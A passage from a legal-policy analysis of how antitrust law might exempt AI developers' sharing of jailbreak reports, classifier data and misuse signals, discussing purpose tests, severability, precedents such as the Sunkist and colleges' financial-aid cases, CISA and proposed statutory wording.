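Under the exclusive standard, Alder's only good option is to persuade the court that the fraud and image prompts were evidence of a single weakness and don't show a second purpose. The first two measures don't help with this, because they count the report's contents and benefits, which may have little to do with the reasons for it. The third is closer to what "purpose" ordinarily means, but it requires the court to infer how Alder would have made a decision it never had to make.

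The "significant" standard largely avoids this problem. The weapons risk is important on all three measures, so the court doesn't have to choose among them.

### Manipulation and hindsight

If courts counted prompts, companies could easily change the count. With 31 more weapons prompts, Alder would have 51 out of 131, and weapons would be the largest subject. It would need 1,520 weapons prompts in all to reduce the other subjects to 5% of the total. Software could write the extra prompts, but Birch would learn very little from them.

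A memo that ranks Alder's reasons is better evidence, but lawyers can write one for every exchange. Kavanaugh held that KBR didn't need to use "magic words" with its employees to obtain the privilege. Similarly, courts should be reluctant to give Alder immunity just because its form has a box marked "weapons".

The greatest danger of a loose standard is that companies will combine a real safety purpose with a commercial one. Suppose Alder and Birch exchange the results of biological weapons tests on their unreleased models, partly because they fear an attack and partly to learn when the other will launch. Because the safety purpose is significant, they would be immune unless another part of the statute excluded the exchange. Immunity for sharing fraud reports is less of a concern because sharing them does little harm to competition.

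Congress could provide that a second purpose of protecting people from AI misuse doesn't affect immunity, but that a substantial purpose of restricting competition defeats it. Alder's report would qualify under this rule, and the exchange meant to reveal launch dates would not. The court would still have to examine commercial motives, but it wouldn't have to weigh the purpose of preventing weapons against the purpose of preventing fraud. Charity law offers a partial model, because an organisation may combine education with religion or scientific research without endangering its exemption.

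This would protect more than cooperation on catastrophic risk, because material about fraud could accompany a genuine weapons warning. Some legislators might object to that, but a report about fraud alone would still fall outside the exemption.

Hindsight creates a different problem. On the figures above, the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 if Alder says nothing. By the time of a trial, Birch's logs will almost certainly show thousands of blocked scams and no attempt to make a nerve agent. Alder's report will look like a fraud warning, even if Alder sent it only because it feared an attack.

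A statute should therefore judge purpose by what the company knew and believed when it acted. The Court of Review noted that the government usually hasn't decided whether to prosecute someone when surveillance begins, which is why it needs only a realistic alternative to prosecution. Alder is in a similar position when it finds a jailbreak and can't yet tell who will use it.

Cases on police roadblocks suggest how a court could judge an automatic feed of account signals. The Court of Review discussed several Supreme Court cases in which the justices considered a roadblock's "programmatic purpose" rather than the thoughts of individual officers. The Supreme Court allowed checkpoints to catch drunk drivers or protect the border but rejected one whose primary purpose was to find drugs, however serious the drug problem was. A court taking this approach to clause 3 would consider why the companies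 designed the feed as they did. A feed that selected mostly romance scammers would have trouble qualifying under a primary-purpose standard, even if it occasionally found someone attacking a water utility.

### A rebuttable presumption of protected purpose

Under a rebuttable presumption, a court accepts a fact unless the other side produces enough evidence against it. Congress could require courts to presume that Alder acted for a protected purpose if, before the exchange, a senior officer signed a statement naming the covered risk, giving the evidence for it and explaining why the recipients needed the material. The plaintiff could try to show that the statement was false.

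In surveillance law, the Court of Review similarly held that a judge should look for the government's purpose in the certification by a senior official, typically the FBI Director, and shouldn't investigate who started the inquiry or which staff took part. When the target is an American, the judge reviews the certification only for clear error but can ask for more information. A comparable rule would prevent a plaintiff from using the fraud team's presence at a meeting as proof of Alder's purpose.

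Courts have less reason to trust a company's certificate. The FBI's applications also need approval from the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General, whereas Alder's officer works for a business that may profit from the exchange. The surveillance court found that even FBI agents had submitted inaccurate affidavits, particularly about what they had shared with prosecutors. But surveillance applications normally have no opponent in court, while an antitrust plaintiff has a strong incentive to expose a false certificate.

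The statute would also have to specify how strong the presumption is. In federal civil cases, a presumption normally requires the plaintiff only to produce some contrary evidence. Alder would then have to prove its purpose. Congress could go further and make the plaintiff prove that Alder had no protected purpose. That would save Alder more money, but it would be hard on a customer who can't see Alder's records before suing.

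Suppose companies make 1,000 exchanges a year, 950 of them honest and 50 of them pretexts for restricting competition. Without a presumption, 20% of the honest exchanges would be denied immunity because of incomplete records, and 10% of the pretexts would receive it. With a presumption, only 2% of the honest exchanges would be denied immunity, but 40% of the pretexts would receive it. The presumption would therefore protect 171 more honest exchanges and 15 more pretexts. It would be worthwhile if the average pretext did less than about 11 times as much harm as the average honest exchange did good.

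That is plausible for jailbreak reports on released models, from which competitors learn little about one another's plans. It is much less plausible for results on unreleased models or for agreements to ban customers. Congress could limit the presumption to exchanges where companies would gain little from a pretext.

A presumption would help Alder less if the law kept an exclusive-purpose standard. The plaintiff could rebut it with evidence of any other substantial purpose, and a few enthusiastic messages from the fraud team might be enough. Under a significant-purpose standard, those messages would be irrelevant, because the plaintiff would have to show that the weapons concern was trivial or false.

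## Separating protected from unprotected parts

The Schiff-Banks bill doesn't settle whether a purpose test would apply to a single report, a clause or the whole agreement. Under a severability rule, a court would judge each part of an agreement separately, so an unprotected part couldn't remove protection from the others.

Lawyers also use "severability" to describe a common provision in contracts and statutes that keeps the rest in force if a court strikes down one part. Such a provision would not decide how much antitrust immunity Alder keeps, and the bill does not contain one.

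### By clause, by item or by use

Congress could divide a mixed arrangement in three ways, each of which needs its own rule and its own records.

| Division | Rule the statute needs | What the companies must record |
|---|---|---|
| By clause | An unprotected clause doesn't affect the others | Why they adopted each clause, and that none was the price of another |
| By item | Each report, data set or signal qualifies by itself, along with whatever the recipient needs to understand it | The date, the recipients, the covered risk, and the reason for including anything about ordinary harm |
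| By use | An unprotected use costs the recipient its protection for that use only | Who received the item, what they did with it and when |

Dividing by clause takes the least work, because lawyers can do it once, when the companies sign the agreement. It doesn't help with Alder's first report, which mixes weapons and fraud in a single clause.

Dividing by item would help with that report, but someone has to decide what is protected every time Alder sends something. Dividing by use postpones that decision until the recipient acts. This suits a stolen payment card when nobody yet knows what the person using it plans to do. It works badly for commercial secrets, which can weaken competition as soon as Birch's managers read them.

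### Exemptions lost through a mixed element

Older exemptions show what can happen when a statute has no rule for separating protected from unprotected parts. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets farmers process and sell their crops together. Sunkist, a citrus cooperative with about 12,000 growers at its base, controlled roughly 70% of the oranges grown in California and Arizona. But about 15% of its local associations were private packing houses that prepared growers' fruit for a fee. Case-Swayne, a juice maker, sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, claiming that Sunkist's system had restricted its supply of oranges.

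In *Case-Swayne Co., Inc. v. Sunkist Growers, Inc.* (1967), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Sunkist couldn't use the farmers' antitrust exemption as a defence, because some of its members were packing houses rather than farmers. The defence failed even though these packing houses handled only about 13% of the fruit and had belonged since at least 1924, and Justice Harlan saw no sign that Sunkist had meant to evade the law.

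Sunkist therefore lost its whole defence to the Section 1 claim because of the defect. Justice White, joined by Justice Stewart, would have removed the immunity only for dealings that involved the packing houses, and let Case-Swayne recover only the losses those dealings caused. Justice Harlan would have excused Sunkist's past conduct unless the packing houses had used their power for their own benefit. Justice Douglas wanted to leave open how much immunity survived. A decade later, the U.S. Supreme Court followed the majority's approach and denied the exemption to an association of chicken producers because not all of its members were farmers.

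Sunkist could at least fix the defect for the future. In 1968 it removed the packing houses from membership and dealt with them by contract, without giving them a vote. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held in *Case-Swayne Co., Inc. v. Sunkist Growers, Inc* (1971) that the reorganised cooperative qualified for the exemption.

Local 3, a labour union that represented electrical workers in New York City, lost less. It persuaded contractors to buy only from local manufacturers that employed its members, then joined the contractors and manufacturers in a scheme to keep outside equipment off the market. Wages rose, but so did prices, and some manufacturers sold the same goods for far less outside the city.

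In *Allen Bradley Co. v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that a union's agreement with an employer not to buy certain goods would have been lawful "standing alone". The union lost its protection for that agreement because it was part of a larger programme to monopolise the trade. But the Court held that the trial judge's injunction was too broad, since it stopped the union from doing by itself what Congress allowed. The injunction could cover only what the union did together with businesses, so the union could still strike and boycott on its own.

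Justice Roberts thought the Court had drawn an unworkable line, because a union could close the market just as effectively by signing a separate, identical agreement with every employer in the city. His objection applies to severability generally, since Alder, Birch and Cedar could split one anticompetitive agreement into four documents that each look innocent.

The most worrying precedent for AI companies comes from Section 568, a temporary antitrust exemption that Congress gave colleges in 1994 for some agreements on financial aid. It applied only if the colleges admitted all students "need-blind", without considering whether they could pay. Former students sued 17 universities in 2022, alleging that the universities had used common rules for calculating aid to reduce competition and that some weren't need-blind.

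The alleged exceptions concerned small groups, such as applicants on waiting lists and the children of donors, but they were enough for Judge Matthew Kennelly to let the case proceed, according to BestColleges' *“568 Cartel” Antitrust Lawsuit Could Cost Elite Universities Billions*. In January 2026 he refused to end it before trial. If one participating school considered need, none could claim immunity, because "the exemption protects agreements, not individual universities", according to Beecher Local's *Elite private colleges can’t cap off price-fixing collusion class action* (2026).

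Under this reading, if one school breaks the rule, every school in the arrangement loses protection, including those that followed the rule and didn't know about the breach. Several universities argued that they should keep the exemption if they hadn't known about another member's admissions policy. The Justice Department replied that their "actual knowledge" was irrelevant, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Financial aid antitrust lawsuit can move ahead judge says* (2022).

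LCW's *Court Allows Claims Challenging Universities' Coordinated Financial Aid Methodology to Move Forward* (2026) explains that whether any school broke the condition remains a disputed fact for trial. Losing the exemption wouldn't automatically make the universities liable. Kennelly said the students' claim needed a full rule-of-reason analysis, partly because the agreement might have had purposes besides suppressing competition.

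Even so, the five remaining universities put their potential liability at $1.7 billion or more after Kennelly certified a class of about 220,000 students in June 2026. Most of the others had already settled, for nearly $320 million in total. Higher Ed Dive's *Cornell, MIT and others can appeal class action status in antitrust case* reports that the appeals court will review only the judge's analysis of expert evidence for the class. The court's decision therefore won't settle whether one school's breach removes every school's immunity. The trial judge has postponed the trial in the meantime, according to Wood's *Ill. Aid-Fixing Trial Delayed As 7th Circ. Review Proceeds* (2026).

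Resigning from such a group may not be enough to escape liability. The University of Pennsylvania sent a resignation letter in January 2020, but Judge Kennelly thought it fell well short of repudiating the agreement. He left for trial the question of whether Penn's later changes to its aid policies amounted to withdrawal. If Cedar discovered that Birch was abusing their exchange, it would need to send a letter and also change what it did with the shared material.

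The results differ largely because Congress attached each exemption to something different. Capper-Volstead protects associations of farmers, so an association with a member who isn't a farmer loses the exemption. The labour statutes protect what unions do by themselves. Section 568 protected agreements among schools that all met a condition.

The Schiff-Banks bill applies its exemption to an exchange and requires each company to prove its own good faith and purpose. That wording favours Alder if only Cedar acted in bad faith. But a plaintiff could cite the colleges' case to argue that an exchange has only one purpose, so Cedar's conduct disqualifies every participant. Congress could prevent that argument by adding one sentence to the bill.

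### Ancillary restraints

Antitrust law has a test for restrictions inside a larger venture. Suppose a baker sells her shop and promises the buyer not to open another across the street for two years. The promise restrains competition, but few people would buy the shop without it. Courts call such a promise an ancillary restraint. In *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel* (1898), Judge William Howard Taft explained that it can be lawful if it serves the main purpose of a lawful contract and goes no further than necessary. The defendants, pipe makers who had rigged bids, lost because their agreement had no purpose except to avoid competing.

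A modern court would ask whether the companies have a legitimate venture apart from the restriction, and whether the restriction is reasonably necessary to make the venture work. If both are true, the court would apply the rule of reason to the restriction, even if the restriction would be illegal per se on its own. Otherwise, the court would judge the restriction by itself, and the venture's benefits wouldn't excuse it.

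Lawyers have begun to discuss the doctrine for AI. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) considers it for collaborations that include research consortia, shared computing and safety initiatives. For Alder's group, the lawful venture is the exchange of safety information, and the companies might add several restrictions to it:

- **A publication delay.** Birch promises not to publish Alder's jailbreak for 30 days. This is probably ancillary, because Alder would hesitate to send a report that could become public before it had repaired its model.
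- **A confidentiality rule.** Only named safety staff may read the reports. This is clearly ancillary, and it also protects competition.
- **A common refusal policy.** All three companies refuse whatever the shared classifier flags. This probably isn't ancillary, because Birch can use the classifier without promising Alder anything about Birch's customers.
- **A common launch date.** No company releases a model before the others. This has nothing to do with exchanging reports.

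The ancillary restraints doctrine applies whether the venture concerns weapons or fraud, so it would help Alder even with material that the bill leaves out. But it gives much weaker protection than an exemption, because an ancillary restraint can still fail under the rule of reason and the companies still have to pay for the litigation. For a drafter, the most useful part of the doctrine is the idea of necessity. A statute could protect the exchange and the restrictions it needs, which would cover the publication delay but leave the refusal policy to be judged separately under ordinary antitrust law.

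### What a recipient may do with a report

The bill already divides information by use. Section 3(b) of the U.S. Senate text requires recipients to use information for a covered purpose and to have controls that limit other uses. Birch might seem to breach this rule by closing the general weakness, since the repair also stops phishing.

Birch probably hasn't breached the rule, because it used the report for "mitigating" a covered risk, which is a covered purpose. Elsewhere in the same section, the drafters used "solely" to limit what the Justice Department may do with a notice of a joint delay, so the word's absence from this rule favors Birch.

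A plaintiff's best reply would rely on section 3(c), which requires every company to prove that its "actions" had an exclusive purpose. If Birch's repair counts as one of those actions, the fact that it also helps prevent fraud matters again. But section 3(c) refers back to the purpose described in subsection (a), which concerns exchanging information and agreeing to limit AI, and repairing one's own model involves neither. Birch has the better argument, but it would have to go to court to learn whether that argument succeeds.

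Other uses are harder to classify.

| What Birch does with the report | Likely position under section 3(b) |
|---|---|
| Closes the weakness for every subject | No breach |
| Closes it although another filter already stops weapons requests | Probably no breach, if Birch wants a second layer of defence against weapons |
| Trains a fraud filter on Alder's phishing examples | Another purpose, so the result depends on Birch's covered use and its controls |
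| Tells its sales staff that Alder's model is unsafe | Another purpose, and one that the controls should limit |

The last two rows show a flaw in the wording. If Birch also used the report to guard against weapons and had reasonable controls, it would seem to satisfy the rule even though an employee had passed the report to the sales team. Under this wording, both the leak and the fraud filter count as other purposes, although only the leak relates to competition.

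The penalty is also unclear. If Birch breaches the rule, "subsection (a) shall not apply" to it. Under a literal reading, Birch could lose its protection for every other report, and even for a properly notified joint delay, by misusing one report. A court would more likely limit the loss to the information Birch misused, since the rule concerns "such information", but the bill doesn't make this limit explicit.

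Congress could instead permit incidental protective use by providing that "a recipient does not lose protection because a repair or safeguard also reduces other harmful misuse of AI." Birch could then fix the weakness everywhere without determining whether it would have let weapons requests through. Birch could focus its controls on keeping reports away from people who set prices and launch dates.

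That sentence wouldn't let Birch train a separate fraud filter on Alder's examples, because the fraud filter doesn't reduce a covered risk. A broader sentence could allow any protective use. The 2015 cybersecurity statute similarly lets the federal government use the threat information it receives against identity theft and some kinds of fraud, as well as cyberattacks. For AI companies, the broader permission would do little harm to competition, but it would give immunity to work whose only connection with catastrophe is the origin of the data. A legislature that wants the exemption to cover only catastrophic risk would probably prefer the narrow version.

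### Dividing the four clauses

The companies' lawyers could now redraft the agreement so that a court can see which parts claim protection.

| Clause | Claims protection | Left to ordinary antitrust law | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jailbreak reports | The weakness, the fix, the weapons result, and enough other results to show how broad the weakness is | Extra phishing examples for Birch's fraud team | By item |
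| 2. Classifier data | The weapons policy and examples, and methods shared to improve weapons filters | The fraud policy and examples, and any promise to refuse fraud requests | By clause |
| 3. Account signals | Signals sent to investigate a covered risk | Signals sent to stop ordinary fraud, and any promise to enforce another company's bans | By item when sent, then by use |
| 4. Unreleased models | Results on weapons and other covered risks | Results on ordinary harm, launch dates and product plans | By item |

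Clause 2 is the easiest to divide. The lawyers can write one clause for the weapons pool and another for the fraud pool, and either leave out the common refusal policy or put it in a separate agreement. They should also record that each company would have joined the weapons pool even without the fraud pool. If Alder contributed its weapons data only because Birch promised to enforce Alder's bans, the clauses would be parts of one bargain, and *Allen Bradley* would be a serious problem.

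Clause 3 needs two stages, in which Alder records what it suspected when it sent the signal and Birch then records what it found and did. If Birch discovers a romance scam and bans the account, a rule permitting incidental use should cover the ban as long as Birch was honestly looking for a covered risk. The promise to enforce other companies' bans belongs in a separate clause, so that a court can reject it and leave the warnings in place.

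Severability works better for separating documents and uses than for separating what people know. Clause 4, for example, can't be cleanly divided, because the test results may reveal a launch date that Alder has deleted.

### A short severability clause

Congress could add something like this to the bill:

A court would decide separately whether the exemption protects each clause of an agreement, each item that a party shares and each use that a recipient makes of that item. A party that loses protection for one clause, item or use would keep it for the others, and would not lose protection because of another party's breach if it had no reason to know of the breach. An item would include whatever a recipient reasonably needs to understand, test or repair a covered risk. A recipient would not lose protection because a repair or safeguard also reduces other harmful misuse of AI. These rules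 would not protect any part that the parties adopted to carry out an unlawful restraint of trade.

Paragraph (2) follows White's approach in the Sunkist case and avoids the result in the colleges' case. It doesn't reward deliberate ignorance, because a company that never asked how Birch handled its reports might have had reason to know about a breach. Paragraph (3) would keep Alder's phishing result in the report if Birch needs it to see how broad the weakness is. Paragraph (5) preserves the rule in *Allen Bradley* and addresses Roberts's worry about splitting one bargain across several documents.

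The clause also affects damages. Suppose Alder bans a business by mistake, and the business loses $2 million. It loses $1.5 million because Birch and Cedar enforced the ban, and $500,000 because a shared weapons classifier wrongly refused its requests. Suppose too that both arrangements would violate antitrust law without the exemption. If the exemption covers the classifier but not the ban, the companies owe three times $1.5 million, or $4.5 million. If they had lost the whole exemption because they promised to ban customers, they would owe three times $2 million, or $6 million.

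The jury would have to decide the two losses separately. In 1962, in an earlier Sunkist case, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a general verdict because the jury might have based it on legally protected cooperation among growers. Asking the jury separate questions would avoid a second trial, which would help the plaintiff as much as the companies.

A plaintiff might fairly object that the parties could end up arguing over thousands of items one by one. To limit this, judges could group items that the companies selected by the same rule, such as all the signals from one automatic feed. The clause would still make some cases longer, and a small business might run out of money before it learned which parts it could challenge.

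### When splitting makes safety worse

A severability rule lets companies separate protected from unprotected material, but cautious lawyers may insist that they do so before sharing anything, which can slow the exchange. Suppose criminals are using Alder's method for 300 successful scams a day against Birch's and Cedar's customers, and Alder's lawyers take four days to sort the report. The delay allows 1,200 more scams, and it gives anyone seeking a nerve agent four more days to use the method. Alder could reduce the damage by sending the weakness and the fix immediately and sorting the examples later. Congress could also protect everything in an urgent report for the first few days, provided that the recipients then delete what they don't need.

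Redacting evidence of ordinary harm can cause a worse problem by hiding a covered risk. If Alder removes the phishing and image results, Birch may conclude that the weakness affects only chemistry. It might add a chemical filter, repeat the nerve agent question, see a refusal and stop investigating. The same method could still get Birch's model to write malware for an attack on a water utility, which is a covered risk.

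Keeping two versions of one classifier causes a similar problem. Alder might share a weapons-only version and keep a fuller one that also covers fraud. Because fraud requests are much more common than weapons requests, a new way of disguising requests will often appear first in a scam. Alder's engineers would fix the fuller version, then wait for a lawyer to decide whether they could use a lesson learned from fraud in the shared one. They would also have to test both versions after every change. Paragraph (3) would let them share the lesson immediately if the weapons filter needed it.

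Removing commercial material has few of these drawbacks. Birch can repair a weakness in its own model without knowing when Alder's model will go on sale or at what price.

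## Listing the protected harms, information and activities

A severability rule helps only after someone decides which parts of Alder's report concern a covered risk. Congress could spare the companies most of that work by listing the kinds of information they may exchange. A court could then look at what Alder sent without having to decide which harm the information was meant to prevent.

### Four kinds of list

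| What the statute lists | Example | What a court asks | Effect on Alder's first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Biological weapons | What might happen? | Covers the nerve agent result but leaves the other two in doubt |
| Information | Jailbreak reports | What did Alder send? | Covers the whole report |
| Activities | Joint testing | What did the companies do together? | Covers the report if it is part of joint testing |
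| Forbidden conduct | Exchanging prices | Did the companies do this? | None, because the report contains no commercial data |

Most exemptions combine two or more of these lists. The Schiff-Banks bill lists six harms as covered risks and also has a short list of forbidden conduct. It has difficulty with dual-purpose safeguards mainly because of the list of harms, since a general weakness in a model doesn't belong to any one of the six.

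A list of protected information avoids this problem because an engineer can usually tell what kind of document she is sending. She knows that it is a jailbreak report even if nobody knows who will use the jailbreak or whether the nerve agent answer was any good. The document Alder sent on Tuesday is still a jailbreak report regardless of what Birch discovers on Friday.

However, the list also covers reports with no connection to catastrophe, so a legislature that adopts it accepts a wider exemption to get a simpler one.

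### Threat indicators and defensive measures

CISA, the 2015 cybersecurity statute, is the best-known example of a list of information. Three definitions, as the U.S. Code (2017) sets them out, do most of the work:

- A **cyber threat indicator** is information necessary to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused.
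- A **defensive measure** is a technique, device, signature or procedure that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability in an information system.
- A **cybersecurity purpose** is protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability.

These definitions don't rank threats by severity, so two banks can exchange a warning about a teenager stealing gift card balances on the same terms as one about a foreign army. The banks need a cybersecurity purpose, but the antitrust exemption in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* doesn't require it to be their only purpose.

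CISA defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its information. A jailbreak may not count as a method of defeating such a control, because Alder trained its model to refuse in order to protect people outside the system. When the model explains a nerve agent to a stranger, the system is still available and nobody's data has leaked. Alder could argue that the jailbreak damages the system's integrity by overriding its owner's restrictions, but CISA also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer term of service, and much jailbreaking does only that.

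The phishing result has a better claim to CISA's protection than the nerve agent result, because CISA's definition of a threat indicator includes methods of getting a legitimate user to defeat a security control unwittingly, as a phishing email does. CISA might protect the phishing result while the Schiff-Banks bill protected the nerve agent result. Neither would cover the sexual image. Just Security considers CISA too focused on traditional cybersecurity to cover the current AI risks. That is right for weapons but too pessimistic for phishing.

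Two other features of CISA would suit AI companies. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows at that time to be unrelated to a threat. This would give the innocent customers in clause 3 some protection without punishing Alder for what it learns later. CISA's list of forbidden conduct is also longer than the Schiff-Banks bill's. It adds customer lists and information about future competitive planning, which clearly includes a launch date.

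CISA's biggest practical weakness is its expiry date, which Congress originally set for 30 September 2025. The law lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026). It also lapsed a second time, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), though that is a minor outlet. The latest extension, reported in September, runs only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

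The House-passed defence bill would extend CISA through 2035, and MeriTalk reports that 35 business associations have asked negotiators to keep that provision. The bill would also define AI and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity, which is different from covering the misuse of AI. The renewal was still unsettled in early December. Negotiators were discussing a funding bill that would last into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). That bill could include another short extension of CISA, as September's bill did.

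### Joint research and reduced damages

The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, which widened a law Congress passed in 1984, lists activities. It covers certain kinds of research and testing without specifying their subject, so joint research on blocking romance scams qualifies as easily as joint research on blocking nerve agents.

The Act then excludes several activities. A joint venture can't divide up a market or restrict what its members sell outside the venture. Its members may exchange information about prices, costs or marketing only if the venture reasonably requires it, a more flexible rule than CISA's flat prohibitions.

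Courts judge any qualifying venture under the rule of reason, but damages are limited to the plaintiff's actual loss only if the companies notify the government. They have 90 days from signing a written agreement to file with the Attorney General and the FTC. One of the agencies then publishes the parties' names and a general description of the work, normally within 30 days, and the limit applies to lawsuits filed after that. The companies must file again when the venture's membership changes.

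The Act gives defendants less protection from lawyers' fees. A winning plaintiff recovers its fees, but a winning defendant recovers them only if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. If a customer brings a reasonable claim in good faith and loses, Alder still pays its own lawyers.

Clauses 1 and 2 of the companies' agreement fit the Act fairly well as testing and research. Clause 3 doesn't, because a warning about a stolen payment card isn't research, and a promise to enforce one another's bans restricts whom each company serves. Clause 4 involves testing, but Alder would have to show that the venture reasonably needed any commercial information in the results.

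Alder, Birch and Cedar have a written agreement to file, but Just Security argues that fast-moving safety work often doesn't suit formal contracts, so the notification procedure will generally be unavailable. For example, an engineer who phones a rival about a flaw she found that morning has no written agreement to send to the Attorney General.

### Violence on television

The Television Program Improvement Act of 1990 is an example of Congress choosing which subjects an antitrust exemption covers. Broadcasters had once regulated themselves under an industry code, until antitrust law ended it. In August 1989 the House voted 399 to 18 to let the industry discuss guidelines on violence. The Senate had already passed a broader version, with an amendment by Senator Jesse Helms that added sexually explicit material and scenes that glorified drug use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *First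 Off* (1989).

The final Act's antitrust exemption covered only violence. Under the U.S. Code's *Television program improvement*, broadcasters' discussions and agreements had to be "for the purpose of, and limited to" voluntary guidelines on the negative impact of violence. The exemption didn't apply to anything that resulted in a boycott, and lasted three years from 1 December 1990.

Broadcasters could have faced a similar dual-purpose problem. A guideline on scenes of sexual assault would naturally cover both the violence and the nudity, but Congress had declined to protect discussions of sexually explicit material. A cautious lawyer might have advised the networks to discuss only the violence in such scenes.

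The industry also took a long time to use the exemption. INTV, the association of independent television stations, adopted its guidelines and parental advisories in June 1993, two and a half years into the three-year exemption (INTV 1993). By its own account, it was the first television organisation to introduce such advisories. That November, with the exemption about to end, it asked the Justice Department whether it could continue.

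The Department of Justice (1993) said it would not challenge the plan. (The press release is dated 25 January 1993, evidently a mistake for 1994.) The Department noted the association's statement that each station made its own decisions about programmes. The guidelines remained in use after the exemption ended because they left those decisions to the stations. This is some evidence that companies can share voluntary standards under ordinary law, although the Department's view didn't bind private plaintiffs.

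### Felstead's two proposals for AI

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes adapting both the research Act and CISA, and offers these ideas as starting points for discussion.

He would amend the research Act so that it could cover joint pauses in development. Companies would have to show that a pause reduces a risk and agree on it through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. A newly found vulnerability or a dangerous new ability could trigger a pause.

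This would stop courts from automatically condemning a joint pause, but they might still find one illegal. The research Act requires judges to consider factors affecting competition, and under the engineers' case, a judge might refuse to count the lives that a pause could save.

Felstead's second proposal is an exemption modelled on CISA, either inside that statute or in a new one. He supports the Law Reform Institute's May 2025 draft, which would protect exchanges of information or assistance "relating to a frontier model risk". The companies would need the purpose of preventing, investigating or mitigating such a risk, but the draft clause doesn't include the word "exclusive", which causes so much trouble in the July 2026 bill.

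How much ordinary harm the draft would cover depends on what counts as a frontier model risk. Felstead's description of catastrophic risk includes a model's vulnerability to jailbreaking, whatever the attacker wants. A statute that used his description would cover this common technical weakness, even if its list appeared to contain only extreme harms.

| Conduct | Research Act with Felstead's amendment | CISA-style exemption using his description of risk |
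|---|---|---|
| Report of a jailbreak tested only on phishing | Covered | Probably covered |
| Fraud examples for a classifier | Covered as research | Doubtful |
| Warning about a romance scammer | Probably not covered | Covered only if the scammer gained unauthorised access |
| Joint pause over a weakness that helps only scammers | Possibly covered | Not covered |
| Agreement to refuse fraud requests | Not covered | Not covered |

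Being "covered" protects companies much less in the first column, where they get the rule of reason and smaller damages, than in the second, where they get immunity. The pause over a scam weakness shows why the triggers need careful drafting. Felstead wants them to be narrow, but "newly identified model vulnerabilities" has no threshold of severity, so companies could use a minor flaw as a reason to delay their products together.

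### How lists go wrong

Lists of specific safeguards become outdated as technology changes. A list of AI safeguards written in 2022 might have included keyword filters but omitted the probes now used to read a model's internal activations. CISA has lasted because its terms are general. Its definition of "defensive measure" is practically the same in the current U.S. Code as in the 2017 edition, although computer security has changed a great deal since then.

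Companies can also apply the labels too broadly. Alder could call a comparison of two unreleased products a "red-team result", or report a reseller as a "misuse signal" because it undercuts Alder's prices. A necessity requirement limits this. CISA protects only information *necessary* to describe or identify a threat, whereas the Schiff-Banks bill protects anything that relates to a covered risk.

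A more serious problem with a wide list of harms is that it could let competitors coordinate their models' answers on contested subjects. If Congress added "disinformation" and "hate" to the covered risks and let companies agree on what to refuse, the three largest developers could decide together what their models will say about an election or a religious dispute. A customer who disliked one developer's answer could not get a different one from the other two. The Helms amendment shows how easily such subjects get onto a list, since legislators disagree about what is harmful.

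CISA's definition of a threat excludes acts that the First Amendment protects, which partly guards against this. An AI statute could copy the exclusion, but engineers would then have to tell unlawful harassment from protected insults before sharing anything. It would be simpler to let companies share tools for preventing any kind of harm, but exempt joint decisions about refusals only when they concern the most extreme harms.

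Congress has three ways to keep a list of information up to date:

- **A residual clause.** CISA's definition ends with "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", unless other law prohibits disclosing it. This adds flexibility without opening the list to everything, because the new item must still describe a threat. An AI statute could likewise cover other technical information about safeguards.
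- **Agency updates.** The Justice Department could add new items by regulation. It would act faster than Congress, but public consultation still takes months, and an administration might add subjects for political reasons. Congress could let temporary additions take effect at once and expire after a year unless the Department confirmed them, and could restrict additions to technical information.
- **A sunset date.** An expiry date forces Congress to look at how companies have used the exemption. If the date comes too soon, companies may hardly have started, as the television stations found, and repeated short extensions leave lawyers guessing.

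A residual clause is the most useful of the three because it applies as soon as an engineer finds something new. A sunset of about ten years would also be reasonable, provided that exchanges made before the exemption expired stayed exempt. Private antitrust plaintiffs generally have four years to sue, so without that guarantee Alder could face a claim in 2038 over a report it lawfully sent in 2036.

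### A combined rule

Congress could use a list of information for technical exchanges and keep the list of catastrophic harms for joint decisions. The text might read:

1. Companies do not violate the antitrust laws by exchanging listed technical information, or helping one another use it, in order to find, prevent or repair misuse of AI. The type of harm does not matter.
2. Listed technical information means methods of defeating safeguards; the test questions, results and fixes that a recipient reasonably needs; classifiers, with their training data, policies and methods; ways of detecting misuse; signals about particular accounts, with the evidence for them; and similar technical information about safeguards.
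3. Each company decides for itself what to refuse, whom to serve and when to release a model. An agreement on any of these, or an exchange of results on unreleased models, is exempt only if it addresses a covered risk and has no other substantial purpose. The companies must notify the Justice Department before acting on such an agreement.
4. This exemption does not protect exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists, computing capacity, launch dates or product plans. A signal about an account suspected of misuse is not a customer list.
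5. A plaintiff may use an exempt exchange as evidence of an agreement that is not exempt.

Paragraph 1 still has a purpose test, but it is easy to meet. Alder must show that it was trying to deal with misuse of AI, and it doesn't matter whether its fraud team or its weapons specialists cared more.

Paragraph 3 keeps the strict test because joint decisions take choices away from customers, which is easier to justify as a guard against nerve agents than against fraud.

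| What Alder, Birch and Cedar do | Result under the combined rule |
|---|---|
| Share the report with all three results | Exempt |
| Share a jailbreak tested only on phishing | Exempt |
| Pool fraud and weapons examples, with separate refusal policies | Exempt |
| Agree to refuse help with nerve agents | Exempt if they give notice and meet the strict test |
| Agree to refuse help with phishing | Ordinary antitrust law |
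| Send the stolen card's details on Tuesday | Exempt, whatever Birch finds on Friday |
| Promise to ban everyone Alder bans | Ordinary antitrust law |
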